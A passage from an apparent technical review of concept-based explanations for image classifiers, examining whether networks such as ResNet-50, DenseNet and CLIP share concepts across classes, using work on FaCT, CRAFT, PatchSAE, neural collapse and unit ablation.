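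Parchami-Araghi and colleagues therefore also removed concepts in order of their contributions, using 400 images from 50 classes. The class score and the accuracy fell faster than when they ordered the concepts by gradients or by Sobol indices, the measure that CRAFT uses. The comparison with Sobol indices may be somewhat unfair because they used far fewer masks relative to the number of concepts than CRAFT does. With so many concepts, even this rough estimate took more than 32,000 passes through the network per image.

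FaCT loses some accuracy. It trains autoencoders on B-cos versions of ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 (another convolutional classifier) and a vision transformer, without changing those networks' weights. The largest drop on ImageNet was under three percentage points. On a dataset of 200 bird species, a smaller network lost less than one point with the dictionary in either of its last two blocks. A B-cos network differs from an ordinary ResNet-50, so the two may not share concepts between classes to the same extent.

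### A basketball game mistaken for volleyball

One FaCT model labelled a photograph of a basketball game "volleyball". Ordinary attribution maps for the "volleyball" and "basketball" scores did not make the reason clear. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used the dictionary in the last block of DenseNet-121 and found four concepts that contributed to both scores: balls, jerseys, people in sports shirts, and limbs. A fifth concept contributed only to "volleyball" and a sixth only to "basketball". They selected these six from the twelve largest contributors to each score.

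They also ran CRAFT on the photograph, using a standard ResNet-50. It produced a readable list of concepts for each sport. Both lists included something that looked like a floor, but nothing links those two concepts, as with the wheels of jeeps and cabs. In FaCT, by contrast, the jersey concept is the same coefficient in both explanations, and its most active images include both sports.

The shared concepts explain why both scores were high, but not necessarily why "volleyball" won. If jerseys add 2 to each score, they have no effect on which is larger. The deciding quantity is

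volleyball score − basketball score = sum over concepts of (contribution to volleyball − contribution to basketball)

The published contributions are percentages of each score's positive total, so these differences are hard to recover. The example does show that two classes can use the same concept, but we would expect these two to have a lot in common because both are ball games played by people in jerseys.

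### Does a concept look the same in different images?

A concept that is active in many classes might pick out jerseys in one and tree bark in another. Some earlier tests of whether concepts are consistent compared them with parts that people outlined, but these outlines cover few classes and leave out parts such as a ship's mast or the white blaze on a dog's face. The C²-score of Parchami-Araghi and colleagues replaces the outlines with DINOv2, a separate vision network that is good at matching corresponding parts of different objects.

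For each pixel i of an image I, DINOv2 and a tool that sharpens its output provide a feature vector h(i), from which they subtract the average over the dataset. They then average these vectors over the region that the concept highlights:

e(I) = Σᵢ m(i) h(i)

Here m(i) is the share of the concept's attribution that falls on pixel i. The consistency of the concept compares every image with every other:

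consistency = Σ s(I) s(J) cos(e(I), e(J)), over all pairs with I ≠ J

where s(I) is the share of the concept's total activation that comes from image I, so images with strong activations count more. Finally,

C² = average consistency of the concepts − consistency of a random concept

Because the sum leaves out comparisons of an image with itself, it can be at most 1 − 1/n for a concept that is equally active in n images. The maximum for a concept with ten images is 0.9, which puts rare concepts at a slight disadvantage.

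In the last block of ResNet-50, FaCT's concepts had a C²-score of 0.37, compared with 0.09 for the single channels of the B-cos network. In the third of DenseNet's four blocks, the scores were 0.39 and 0.11. Thirty-eight participants also rated how interpretable the concepts were. Each participant's ranking of late-layer concepts correlated positively with the C² ranking, and for 20 participants the correlation was above 0.7.

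The heat maps seemed to matter most for simple patterns in early layers. One concept responded to upward curves, and its rating rose by 2.5 points out of 5 when people could see where it was active. It makes sense that heat maps would help with widely shared concepts, because the pictures may have nothing else in common. However, the reported average gains are for concepts that received low ratings without heat maps. A second group of people would probably have rated some of these higher even without heat maps.

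The score also depends on what DINOv2 represents as similar. One channel described earlier responded to watermark lettering, a puma's whiskers and spider webs, which all contain thin pale strokes. If DINOv2 represents these very differently, the C²-score would be low even though the network reuses the pattern. The score may therefore underrate the simple patterns that appear in the widest range of classes.

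### Random regions of one class already look alike

The baseline matters a great deal for class-based discovery. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues computed it by giving a "random concept" a random attribution map on every image. This concept's consistency was 0.0005 over all of ImageNet but averaged 0.40 within a single class, with a standard deviation of 0.12 between classes.

Random parts of two photographs of chain saws are quite likely to show saws, wood or people in work clothes, so their DINOv2 features are similar. Random parts of two arbitrary ImageNet photographs usually have little in common. Since the average feature has been removed, their similarities are positive for some pairs and negative for others, so they nearly cancel out.

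A class-based method can thus reach a consistency of 0.40 without having found a concept. Suppose a chain-saw concept has a consistency of 0.55 among pictures of chain saws, and a concept active in 100 classes has a consistency of 0.45 among pictures of all those classes. The chain-saw concept has the higher raw consistency, but subtracting the baselines of about 0.40 and 0 leaves about 0.15 for the chain-saw concept and 0.45 for the shared one.

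The same caution applies when people judge class-based concepts. A row of similar-looking patches is weaker evidence of a concept if other patches from the class look similar too. CRAFT accounts for this by taking the odd crop in its test from the same class, and ACE does so by comparing against random segments of the same class. DCNE made no such comparison for the clusters of bird parts it found within each species.

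Subtracting the baseline probably goes too far in the other direction, though. A perfect class-based concept could score only about 0.60, while a perfect shared one could score nearly 1. Some of FaCT's reported lead over CRAFT may come from this difference in range. One could instead divide by the room that is left:

adjusted consistency = (consistency − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A class-based concept with a consistency of 0.70 would then score 0.50 instead of 0.30. Each class would need its own baseline because random regions agree much more in some classes than in others.

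### Counting the classes that use a concept

To measure how widely a concept is shared, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues use concept-label entropy. Let p(l) be the share of the concept's total activation that falls on images of class l. The entropy is

H = −Σ p(l) ln p(l), summed over all classes

The entropy H is 0 if the concept is active in only one class and ln n if its activation is spread evenly over n classes, so e^H gives an equivalent number of classes.

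| Where the activation falls | Entropy | Equivalent number of classes |
|---|---|---|
| One class | 0 | 1 |
| Two classes, evenly | 0.69 | 2 |
| 50 unrelated classes, evenly | 3.91 | 50 |
| Half on one class, half spread evenly over the other 999 | 4.15 | 63 |
| ImageNet's 118 dog classes, evenly | 4.77 | 118 |
| All 1,000 classes, evenly | 6.91 | 1,000 |

In DenseNet and the transformer, the entropies varied widely even in the last block. A "fox head" concept belonged to only two classes, "animal eyes" covered many species, and "fur" and "white shirt" were also widely shared. In DenseNet, high-entropy concepts made up a larger share of the dictionary in an earlier block than in the last one. The results are charted without exact values, so we can't tell how many of the thousands of concepts are shared by, say, ten or more classes.

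The trend across layers may also owe something to the dictionaries. In DenseNet they had these settings:

| Block | Concepts in the dictionary | Concepts active per position |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 4 | 8,192 | 32 |
| 3 of 4 | 16,384 | 32 |
| 4 of 4 | 16,384 | 16 |

A smaller dictionary leaves less room for specific concepts, as with the 53 concepts for 50 animals, while allowing fewer active concepts per position could favour them. When the team changed only the limit on active concepts at a given layer, the resulting dictionaries had a stability score of 0.76 in the second block and 0.70 in the last, so the limit affects the concepts to some extent. Fitting dictionaries of the same size, with the same limit, at every layer would show how much of the trend comes from the network rather than from these settings.

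High entropy alone is also weak evidence of reuse. The table shows that a dog's nose can have a higher entropy than a concept shared by 50 unrelated classes, because ImageNet has so many dog classes. A concept can have an entropy above 4 even when half of its activation falls on a single class. A random concept, which highlights arbitrary regions in every image, would come close to the maximum of 6.91.

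In FaCT's second block, a few concepts were active in every image. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues suspect that these concepts represent the average activation, which an autoencoder without biases has to reconstruct from its dictionary. Removing them made accuracy collapse. All classes share these concepts and every prediction depends on them, but they may carry no information about what is in the image.

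So we need both measures. "Helmet" and "muzzle" are good candidates for shared concepts because they are active in several classes and have high C²-scores. A count of the concepts that score high on both measures would largely answer how much the network shares, but the published results don't include one.

### The concepts that matter for a class

Entropy can't distinguish a concept shared by 118 kinds of dog from one shared by 118 unrelated blue things. Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, suggest also using the standard deviation of the class labels. ImageNet's numbering largely follows a hierarchy of word meanings, so related classes tend to have nearby numbers. If the dogs are numbered consecutively, a concept spread evenly over them has a standard deviation of 34, compared with 289 for one spread evenly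 over all 1,000 classes. The measure is rough because a single line of numbers can't represent every relationship in a branching hierarchy.

Lim and colleagues' method, PatchSAE, fits a dictionary of 49,152 concepts to the second-to-last layer of CLIP's image encoder. CLIP learned from images paired with text, without a fixed list of classes, and it classifies an image by comparing it with the name of each class. Lim and colleagues calculate entropy only from the images that activate a concept most strongly, so their values aren't comparable with FaCT's. They also found that many rarely active concepts with high entropy had no clear meaning, which is another reason not to treat high entropy as reuse.

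PatchSAE ranks concepts by counting the image patches where each concept's coefficient exceeds a small threshold. It counts within one class to find that class's typical concepts, and across the whole dataset to find those that are common everywhere. Lim and colleagues then removed some of the concepts from the rebuilt activations and measured CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet. Accuracy was 68.25% with the original activations, 64.82% with activations rebuilt from all the concepts, and 0.1%, which is chance level, with none.

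Removing the most common concepts of the whole dataset, or random ones, made little difference until many were gone. Removing each class's own top concepts lowered accuracy sharply. Those top concepts could still be shared between classes. A wheel concept, for example, could be among the top concepts for 50 kinds of vehicle but rank low for the whole dataset because it is absent from 95% of the classes. The results therefore don't show that classification relies on class-specific concepts or that shared ones hardly matter. The overlap between the top concepts of different classes would be more informative, but the paper doesn't report it.

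The test may also give away part of the answer, because the choice of concepts to keep or remove seems to depend on each image's true class. If CLIP classifies an image of a hen using only the concepts typical of hens, that selection hints at the correct class.

Another experiment gives better evidence of reuse. Lim and colleagues studied MaPLe, a method that adapts CLIP to a new task by adding learned inputs without changing its weights. On a dataset of flowers, MaPLe raised accuracy on the classes it trained on from 56.3% to 88.1%. Yet on average, almost 11 top concepts per class stayed the same, and only about one in a hundred classes gained or lost one. They found a similar overlap on most of the 11 datasets they tested. The clearest exception was a set of satellite images, where 6.9 top concepts per class stayed, 4.1 were new and 0.5 disappeared.

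Adaptation apparently changed which class the concepts counted towards more than it changed the concepts themselves. In that sense, CLIP already had concepts it could use for new classes. Some of this stability is unsurprising, since the weights didn't change. The dictionary also came from CLIP before adaptation, so it may have no vector for a pattern that only adaptation creates. The team partly addressed this by training a dictionary on an adapted model, which gave consistent results in the removal test on ImageNet.

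### Following shared concepts through ResNet-50

A shared concept in one layer may feed different concepts in the next. In *Decompose the Model*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2024) trace such connections through ResNet-50 using generalized integrated gradients. They take one activation vector from each of 50,000 ImageNet images, favouring positions that contributed strongly to the network's answer so that sky and grass don't dominate. They split these vectors into two clusters and keep splitting the clusters until there are eight times as many clusters as channels in the layer. The centre of each cluster becomes a concept vector.

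In the last stage, which has 2,048 channels, clustering 50,000 activations produces 16,384 concepts, or about three activations per concept. A cluster that small can include only a few classes. Classes mainly come to share concepts in the next step, when the method represents each activation as a sum of a few concept vectors. An activation from a junco image can then use a vector whose cluster contained no junco activations.

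To measure how much concept q in one layer contributes to concept t in a later one, the method gradually scales all the coefficients in the earlier layer from zero to their actual values:

contribution of q to t = u × ∫₀¹ (slope of t with respect to u when the coefficients are scaled by α) dα

Here u is the coefficient of q, and t is the later layer's total response in the direction of concept t. Averaging the slope along the way helps when the response levels off, because the slope at the end might be close to zero even if the concept had raised the response a lot. The same calculation works for a class score.

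Kim and colleagues drew a graph of the concepts that led to each answer for pictures of a house finch and a junco. The two classes shared a "bird chest" concept in one layer and a "round head" concept in an earlier one. The image closest to the round-head vector showed a girl's head, so the concept seems to cover round heads in general.

The graph shows a path from each concept to both classes, which a list of shared concepts can't show. But it includes only the five most important concepts and the three most important shared concepts from the thousands in a layer, and both classes are small songbirds, so it doesn't show how common such sharing is. The team also tested the connections by removing concepts from one layer in order of their contribution to a concept in the next. This weakened the later concept much faster than removing concepts at random. But random removal is a weak baseline,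 and the test covered only 20 images and the five most important concepts in each.

### What transfers from one set of classes to another

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues studied the effect of depth in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), before researchers had dictionaries of this kind. They randomly split ImageNet's classes into two sets of 500, A and B, and trained an eight-layer network on each. They then copied the first n layers of network A, froze them, and trained new layers on top to recognise the classes in B. If the copied layers work as well as network B's own, what they detect is useful for both sets of classes.

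Copying and freezing layers can itself reduce accuracy, so they also copied and froze the first n layers of a network trained on B and retrained the rest on B. With one or two copied layers, neither version lost notable accuracy. With four or five, even the network built on B's layers did worse, apparently because neighbouring layers had come to depend on each other in ways the new layers couldn't relearn. With six or seven, this problem had mostly disappeared, so the remaining loss came mainly from features specific to the classes in A.

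That loss was fairly small. With all seven layers copied, accuracy was about eight percentage points below that of a network trained entirely on B. But a random split puts similar classes in both halves. ImageNet has 13 kinds of cat, so six or seven would usually end up on each side. When Yosinski and colleagues instead put man-made things in one half and natural things in the other, the loss rose to about 25 points.

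This suggests that features in deeper layers are shared by a narrower range of classes. Early layers detect edges and patches of colour, which are useful for almost any class. In later layers, related classes still share many features, but a cat and a lorry share fewer. The network is small by today's standards, and the experiment tests whole layers rather than individual concepts. The new layers could combine old features in new ways, so good transfer doesn't require the two sets of classes to use the same concept vectors.

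### When every image of a class gives the same activation

In the last layer, training may go further and remove the differences between images of the same class. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained three types of convolutional network on seven datasets, including ImageNet, and kept training long after the networks had labelled nearly all their training images correctly. They measured the activations passed to the final classification step.

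The activations of each class moved closer and closer to a single point, the class mean. The class means also became regularly spaced. After subtracting the average of them all, they approached equal lengths, and the cosine between any two of C classes approached

cos = −1 / (C − 1)

Two class means point in opposite directions, three form an equilateral triangle, and four form a regular tetrahedron. With 1,000 classes, the cosine between any two means is about −0.001, so they are almost perpendicular. The final layer's weight vectors lined up with the class means, and the network more often chose the class with the nearest mean.

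If this collapse were complete, all jeeps would have the same activation in the layer, whether their wheels were visible or hidden in deep mud. A jeep would also be as far from a cab as from a rabbit, since all pairs of classes would be equally far apart.

Suppose the means of four classes, jeep, cab, rabbit and squirrel, have length 1 and the cosine between any two is −1/3. Adding the jeep and cab means gives a direction we could call "vehicle". Its inner product is 2/3 with each vehicle's mean and −2/3 with each animal's. But adding the jeep and rabbit means separates those two classes from the others equally well, so the geometry gives no reason to prefer the meaningful pair. A sparse dictionary would reconstruct the layer most easily with one vector per class, which would leave no shared concepts to find.

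### Why shared concepts can survive in the last block

Real networks don't seem to collapse completely, at least on new images. Collapse is a limit that networks approach during long training, and Papyan and colleagues measured the shrinking variation on training images. At the end of training, their ImageNet networks classified between 50% and 64% of the test images correctly. The networks' answers on test images increasingly matched the nearest class mean, so a third or more of these images probably lay closer to the mean of a wrong class than to their own, which means that test images of the same class can't all have been at one point.

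It also matters where in the network the activations are measured. In a ResNet, the final layer receives activations averaged over all positions, while concept discovery usually works with the activations at each position. Two images could have the same average even if one position responds to a wheel and another to a door. So even if the averages collapse, the activations before averaging may still represent distinct parts.

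FaCT provides more direct evidence, because its B-cos networks learned from class labels and still had shared concepts in their last block. The ball, jersey and limb concepts in the basketball picture all came from that block. A separate "limbs" concept would serve no purpose in a network that had reduced each picture to its class at that stage. This evidence comes from the separate positions, though, and it would be useful to measure collapse in the same networks.

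CLIP also represents differences within a class. Lim and colleagues compared two pictures of hens. Both activated the same "hen" concept, but a "yellow" concept was active in only one and a "net" concept only in the other. In *ConceptScope*, Choi and Lim (2025) used a dictionary fitted to CLIP to examine ImageNet. They found that about 75% of the pictures of leatherback sea turtles showed them on beaches and about 15% underwater. They call the beach a context concept, because it often appears with the class but isn't needed to recognise it. The same concept can be active for anything else photographed on a beach.

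These examples are weaker evidence about ordinary classifiers. CLIP was trained to match pictures with text, which may mention the beach as well as the turtle, so its training encouraged it to represent both. Training a network only to predict the label "leatherback turtle" gives it less incentive to represent the beach separately, especially if the beach helps predict that label.

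## Does the network use a shared concept when it decides?

A network can detect a pattern in images of many classes without using it to recognise all of those classes. If it relies on clear sky to recognise aeroplanes, it will also detect sky behind barns and lighthouses, even if its answers for those classes don't depend on it.

The last layer, where the score of class k is wₖ · a plus a constant, shows this most simply. If the activation a contains an amount u of the concept vector v, removing it gives

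change in the score of class k = −u (wₖ · v)

Class k's score doesn't change if wₖ is perpendicular to v. If wₖ · v is the same for every class, all scores shift by the same amount and the network's answer stays the same. Researchers can't detect either case from a concept's top patches, because the patches depend only on u and v. The formula doesn't hold in earlier layers, so researchers have to ablate the concept there, which means removing it and running the rest of the network. Even exact contributions like FaCT's can't replace ablation.

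### What removing a wheel could reveal

Suppose one search finds a wheel vector in photographs of jeeps and another finds one in photographs of cabs. The table shows how the two class scores might change, with made-up numbers:

| How the network handles wheels | Remove the jeeps' wheel vector | Remove the cabs' wheel vector |
|---|---|---|
| One concept, same effect in both classes | Jeep −4, cab −4 | Jeep −4, cab −4 |
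| One concept, different effects | Jeep −4, cab 0 | Jeep −4, cab 0 |
| Two look-alike concepts, handled separately | Jeep −4, cab 0 | Jeep 0, cab −4 |

Only the top row shows a fully shared vocabulary. If we removed only the jeeps' vector, we couldn't tell whether the network ignores a shared wheel concept when it classifies cabs or has a separate wheel concept for them, so we also need the right-hand column. Real vectors overlap, so real results would probably fall somewhere between the rows.

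### Removing one channel at a time

Early ablation studies removed single channels, usually called units. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) and a 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet. They set one unit to zero in every image and measured how much worse the network did on test images. They then compared the damage with the unit's class selectivity:

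selectivity = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

Here μ₁ is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ₂ is its average for all other classes. A unit active for only one class scores 1, and a unit equally active for all classes scores 0.

A unit's selectivity was a poor guide to how much damage its removal caused. The rank correlation between the two was 0.095 for digits and −0.428 for CIFAR-10, where the negative relationship came almost entirely from early layers. In the ImageNet network, removing highly selective units did no more damage than removing others.

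The index can't separate shared units from class-specific ones, so this result doesn't establish that networks rely on shared units at least as much. A wheel unit that is equally active for 50 vehicle classes and inactive for the rest of ImageNet's 1,000 classes has a selectivity of 0.91, because activity in 49 of the other 999 classes barely raises the average across them. Morcos and colleagues got similar results with mutual information, a measure that also detects units informative about several classes. They note that they did not test selectivity for features such as wheels.

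Averaging the loss in accuracy over all classes also hides large losses in individual classes. If one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes depended entirely on a single unit, removing that unit would lower overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points.

### Damage to particular classes

*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) measured how removing individual units affected accuracy on each class. It tested two classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-18, with one version of each trained on ImageNet and another on Places, a collection of 365 kinds of scene. Removing a unit that responded to beds from the last convolutional layer of the Places AlexNet lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered it by 23 points for "youth hostel" and 15 for "bedroom". Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy by 50 points for "waterfall" and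 also hurt "fountain" and "hot spring". In the ImageNet version, removing a wheel unit did the most damage to three classes in which wheels are an important part.

These results are direct evidence of reuse, because removing a single unit made the network worse at several classes, and those classes matched what the unit seemed to detect. The largest of 365 drops will look big by chance even for a useless unit, but when Zhou and colleagues ran the same test on random directions in activation space, the maximum drops were smaller than for the real units.

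Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, removed groups of units from VGG-16, a convolutional classifier trained on the same 365 scenes. They ranked the 512 units of the last convolutional layer by how much each mattered for recognizing a class in training images, then measured how much accuracy fell on separate images when they removed the units. For "ski resort", the top four units detected snow, mountains, houses and trees.

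| Units removed | Telling ski resorts from other scenes (chance 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The pattern held across classes. Removing a class's 20 most important units reduced accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6 points.

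The 20 ski-resort units also matter to other classes. Overall accuracy fell by only 0.7 points, but that adds up to about 255 points over 365 classes. Ski resorts can account for at most 100 of those points, so other classes must have lost at least 150 or so in total.

Bau and colleagues also counted, for each unit, how many of the 365 classes had it among their four most important units. Some overlap was unavoidable, because the 365 lists have 1,460 places and the layer has only 512 units. But the units on the most lists also best matched concepts people can name, such as "tree", and units on one list or none matched less well. There would be no obvious reason for this pattern if the network had reused units arbitrarily to save space.

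Not every unit is shared, however. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that some units mattered to most classes, some only to specific classes and some not at all.

### When nothing happens after a removal

Damage after removing a unit is stronger evidence that the network uses the unit than a lack of damage is that it doesn't. Suppose two units both detect wheels and the next layer responds if either is active. Removing either one alone changes nothing, but removing both could ruin the network's answers for jeeps. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) cites such redundancy as one reason single-unit ablations can mislead, and adds that they can't show whether a network needed to learn selective units.

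Leavitt and Morcos tested whether networks need class selectivity by penalising it during training. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) recounts their finding that networks don't need to learn it and sometimes do better without it. However, *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that selectivity is important for learning during the first epochs, or passes through the training data. A finished network may thus contain class-selective units that helped it learn but that it no longer needs much.

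Training also affects how widely a network spreads information. When Zhou and colleagues randomly switched off half the channels of one layer during training, removing any single unit of that layer did much less damage. The network was only two points less accurate. It presumably still had to recognise beds, but it relied less heavily on one unit to do so.

### Units that respond to unrelated things

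Two classes can depend on the same unit without sharing a concept. If a unit responds to both beds and bridges, removing it would hurt "bedroom" and "viaduct", which would look like concept reuse in a table of damaged classes. Real units can be similarly mixed, like the channel that responded to watermarks, whiskers and spider webs.

We can't dismiss these units as unimportant. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018), discussing the results of Morcos and colleagues, notes that units critical to the computation were as likely to have ambiguous responses as clear ones. The strongest cases of reuse are therefore those where the damaged classes share the detected object, such as a bed or a wheel. Even these cases rely on a unit's top images, so a bed unit's weaker responses might be to something else.

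Researchers can instead ablate a direction that mixes several units. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) treats directions and the entries of a sparse autoencoder as units in their own right. This can separate beds from bridges if the two have different directions, but it raises the problem of what exactly to subtract. In the four-patch example, one possible car-wheel vector was (2, 1, 0), and the car door's activation was (0, 3, 0). NMF gives the door a wheel coefficient of zero, so deleting that coefficient leaves the door alone. Another common method removes everything that points along the vector:

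(0, 3, 0) − 0.6 × (2, 1, 0) = (−1.2, 2.4, 0)

The door had no wheel, but removing "wheel" took away some of its paint and produced a negative value, which this layer never outputs. If the "car" score then fell, we might wrongly conclude that the network had detected a wheel in the door.

The choice of removal method affects real explanations too. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) reports that the concepts in an explanation varied with the algorithm used to remove them. In one case involving the labels "equine" and "car", the concept "road" had a positive sign with one algorithm and a negative sign with another. So a difference in a concept's effect between two classes is convincing only if it still appears when the removal method changes.

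### Building a basketball picture from other classes

Another approach is to add concepts instead of removing them. If classes are made of shared parts, it should be possible to assemble one class from pieces of others. Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025), in *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, tried this for every ImageNet class.

For each class, they took about 500 images that ResNet-50 assigned to it and recorded the activations in the last convolutional layer. They set positions that counted against the class to zero, weighted the others by their contribution, and used NMF to find four concept vectors. They also cut every training image into nine crops, which gave 11.5 million crops. For each vector, they picked the crop whose average activation was most similar to it. They then stacked the four chosen crops into one tall image and passed it through the network.

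When they allowed any crop, the network recognised the intended class for 99.6% of classes. But a single crop might already look like a basketball game to the network, so they then excluded every crop that the network assigned to the target class, and every crop from an image that it assigned to that class. The network still assigned the combined image to the target class for 911 of the 1,000 classes. On a sample of 100 classes, a ResNet-34 and a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial attacks each did so for 86%.

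When the network saw the four crops for "basketball" separately, it labelled them "jack-o'-lantern", "volleyball", "volleyball" and "horizontal bar". When it saw them together, it labelled them "basketball" with a confidence of 0.96.

One explanation is that each crop contains some evidence for basketball but more for something else. Because ResNet-50 averages its last activations over all positions, a stack's score should be roughly the average of its crops' scores. With made-up numbers:

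| Crop | Basketball | Volleyball | Jack-o'-lantern | Horizontal bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Second | 6 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Third | 6 | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| Fourth | 6 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Average | 6 | 4.25 | 2 | 3.25 |

Basketball ranks second in every crop but first overall. We would expect this if classes are built from parts that each fit several classes, and only one class fits all of the parts together.

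Averaging alone can't explain this result, though. The second and third crops, a numbered jersey and feet on a hall floor, were enough by themselves to give "basketball" with a confidence of 0.87. If the network scores volleyball above basketball for each crop separately, volleyball must also have the higher average, so the crops must affect each other before the last layer. The network may combine jersey and floor into stronger evidence for basketball, or the unusual shape of the stacked image may change the activations.

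The experiment is good evidence that parts from pictures the network assigns to other classes can count towards the target. It's less clear how general those parts are. Excluding crops that the network classifies as "basketball" still leaves crops for which basketball is a close second, and choosing the best match among millions favours those crops. Some may even show basketball, because the rule excludes crops by the network's answers, not their true labels. A control could stack four crops for which the network ranks the target second but which don't match the target's concept vectors. If these worked equally well, the concepts would add little.

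The count of 911 also doesn't show whether the borrowed parts come from closely related classes. A dog breed could often borrow its head and fur from one of ImageNet's many similar breeds. Herdt and Otero Baguer expect the method to fail for a network that only separates aeroplanes from dogs, because no picture of an aeroplane contains the parts of a dog. A version that also excluded related classes would test broad reuse better.

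At an earlier layer, the test succeeded for 56% of classes when all crops were allowed, but for 85% when crops of the target class were excluded. Excluding those crops should make the task harder, so the success rate apparently depends on more than how well the vectors capture the class.

### Why importance scores can mislead

A list of concepts with importance scores, such as CRAFT's Sobol indices, seems to show how the network reached its answer. Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2026), checked this by trying to recompute the answer from the list. Their measure, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), estimates the score of class i as

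ŷᵢ = αᵢ₁p₁ + αᵢ₂p₂ + … + αᵢₖpₖ

where pⱼ is the amount of the class's j-th concept in the image and αᵢⱼ is its importance. SURF compares these estimates with the network's real output for all classes, not only the predicted one. One of its two error measures is half the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and real class probabilities. It is 0 if they agree completely and 1 if they don't overlap at all.

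One test of the measure started from an explanation that was perfect by construction, using the final layer's own weight vectors as concepts and their lengths as importances. Replacing the importances with random numbers raised the probability error from 0 to 0.862, but the estimate still picked the network's top class for 97.5% of images. That class usually kept the highest score because each vector still pointed towards its own class. An explanation can therefore predict the network's top class even when its importances are meaningless. An older test, designed for ICE, gave the random importances a perfect score because it doesn't use importances.

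Kumar and Ahuja then used five concepts per class to compare seven methods on a ResNet-50 adapted to Caltech-101, a collection of images of everyday objects. Two of the methods are new here. CDISCO finds vectors with a matrix factorization related to PCA, and HU-MCD is a version of MCD that uses SAM's outlines.

| Method | Probability error | Same top class as the network |
|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 0.2% |
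| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2% |

They conclude that none of the seven methods is faithful. The autoencoder came closest on this task, but MCD did better at predicting attributes of faces. For most of the methods, they attribute the problem to class-specific vectors, which come only from a class's own images and reconstruct other images badly. For example, five rabbit vectors can't describe a lorry, so the estimated "rabbit" score for a lorry is unreliable. This is a weakness of class-based explanations, but it doesn't show that the network keeps separate concepts for each class, because the rabbit vectors would lack a wheel concept even if other classes shared one.

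The test may underrate some methods. A Sobol index can't be negative, and Fel and colleagues never meant it as a weight in a sum, so multiplying it by a concept's coefficient could give a poor estimate even if the index ranks the concepts correctly. SURF also covers only the final layer. ConceptSHAP fits one dictionary for all classes and did nearly as badly as CDISCO, so pooling the classes doesn't make an explanation faithful.

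Importance scores also change with choices that have nothing to do with the network. *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty Aware* (2023) reports that, for the class "tree farm", one estimator selected "forest", "pot" and "sweater" while another selected "foliage", "forest" and "grass". When Ramaswamy used two sets of example images to explain one network's hockey-arena class, one set gave "grandstand", "goal", "ice-rink" and "skate-board", and the other gave "plaything" and "road". If two classes have different lists of important concepts, the difference may therefore come from the estimator or the examples rather than the network.

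Kumar and Ahuja also reject deletion tests. Setting a concept to zero may not remove it cleanly, and it can create activations unlike any the network normally produces. Later layers may respond to these unpredictably. The same objection applies to the unit ablations above. Morcos and colleagues found, for instance, that fixing units at their average value did more damage than setting them to zero. Still, unpredictable responses wouldn't easily explain why removing a bed unit hurts recognition of bedrooms and youth hostels in particular. The objection matters less in the final layer, because the scores there are simple sums.

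### Same concept, different effects

Comparing one unit's effects across classes can distinguish between the top two rows of the wheel table, at least when the unit has a single meaning. The bed unit nearly fits the top row, since removing it lowered accuracy for both bedrooms and youth hostels.

Grass may be an example of the middle row. The ResNet-50 trained to resist attacks has trouble telling Alaskan malamutes from Siberian huskies, and Herdt and Otero Baguer noticed grass in three of the four concepts that favoured "malamute" over "husky". They pasted a patch of grass, or a black patch of the same size, into 128 images that the network had labelled "husky". They also pasted in a dog's head, which the fourth concept showed.

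| Pasted into the image | Average probability of "husky" | Average probability of "malamute" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.165 | 0.080 |
| Black patch | 0.143 | 0.071 |
| Grass | 0.117 | 0.100 |
| Dog's head | 0.444 | 0.325 |

Compared with the black patch, grass lowered the probability of "husky" and raised that of "malamute". The head raised both, although the method had selected it as a concept that separates the two breeds. The differences for grass are small, and because the probabilities sum to one, a higher "malamute" score alone could lower the probability of "husky". The raw scores would show whether grass lowers the "husky" score itself.

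A concept's effect can also depend on its surroundings. Bau and colleagues switched on the same 20 "door" units at different places in a network that generates pictures of churches. A door appeared on buildings, in a size and style that suited the wall, but almost nothing happened on trees or in the sky. The later layers evidently use the context, so a concept can have different effects even if its meaning stays the same. A classifier may work differently, but averaging a concept's effect over a whole class could hide the same kind of variation.

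Look-alike concepts are harder to detect, because none of these studies found matching vectors in two classes and removed each in turn. The combined crops are some evidence that the network doesn't handle the classes completely separately, since jerseys from pictures it labels "volleyball" also count towards "basketball". But they don't show whether the same direction supports "volleyball". In VGG-16, Bau and colleagues found more than one unit for "airplane" and more than one for "head". These could be duplicates that contribute to the same classes, or one could matter for runways and another for hangars. Removing each unit separately and comparing which classes the network then recognizes less well would help distinguish these possibilities, but they don't report that comparison for these units.

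## Are the discovered concepts in the network, or made by the method?

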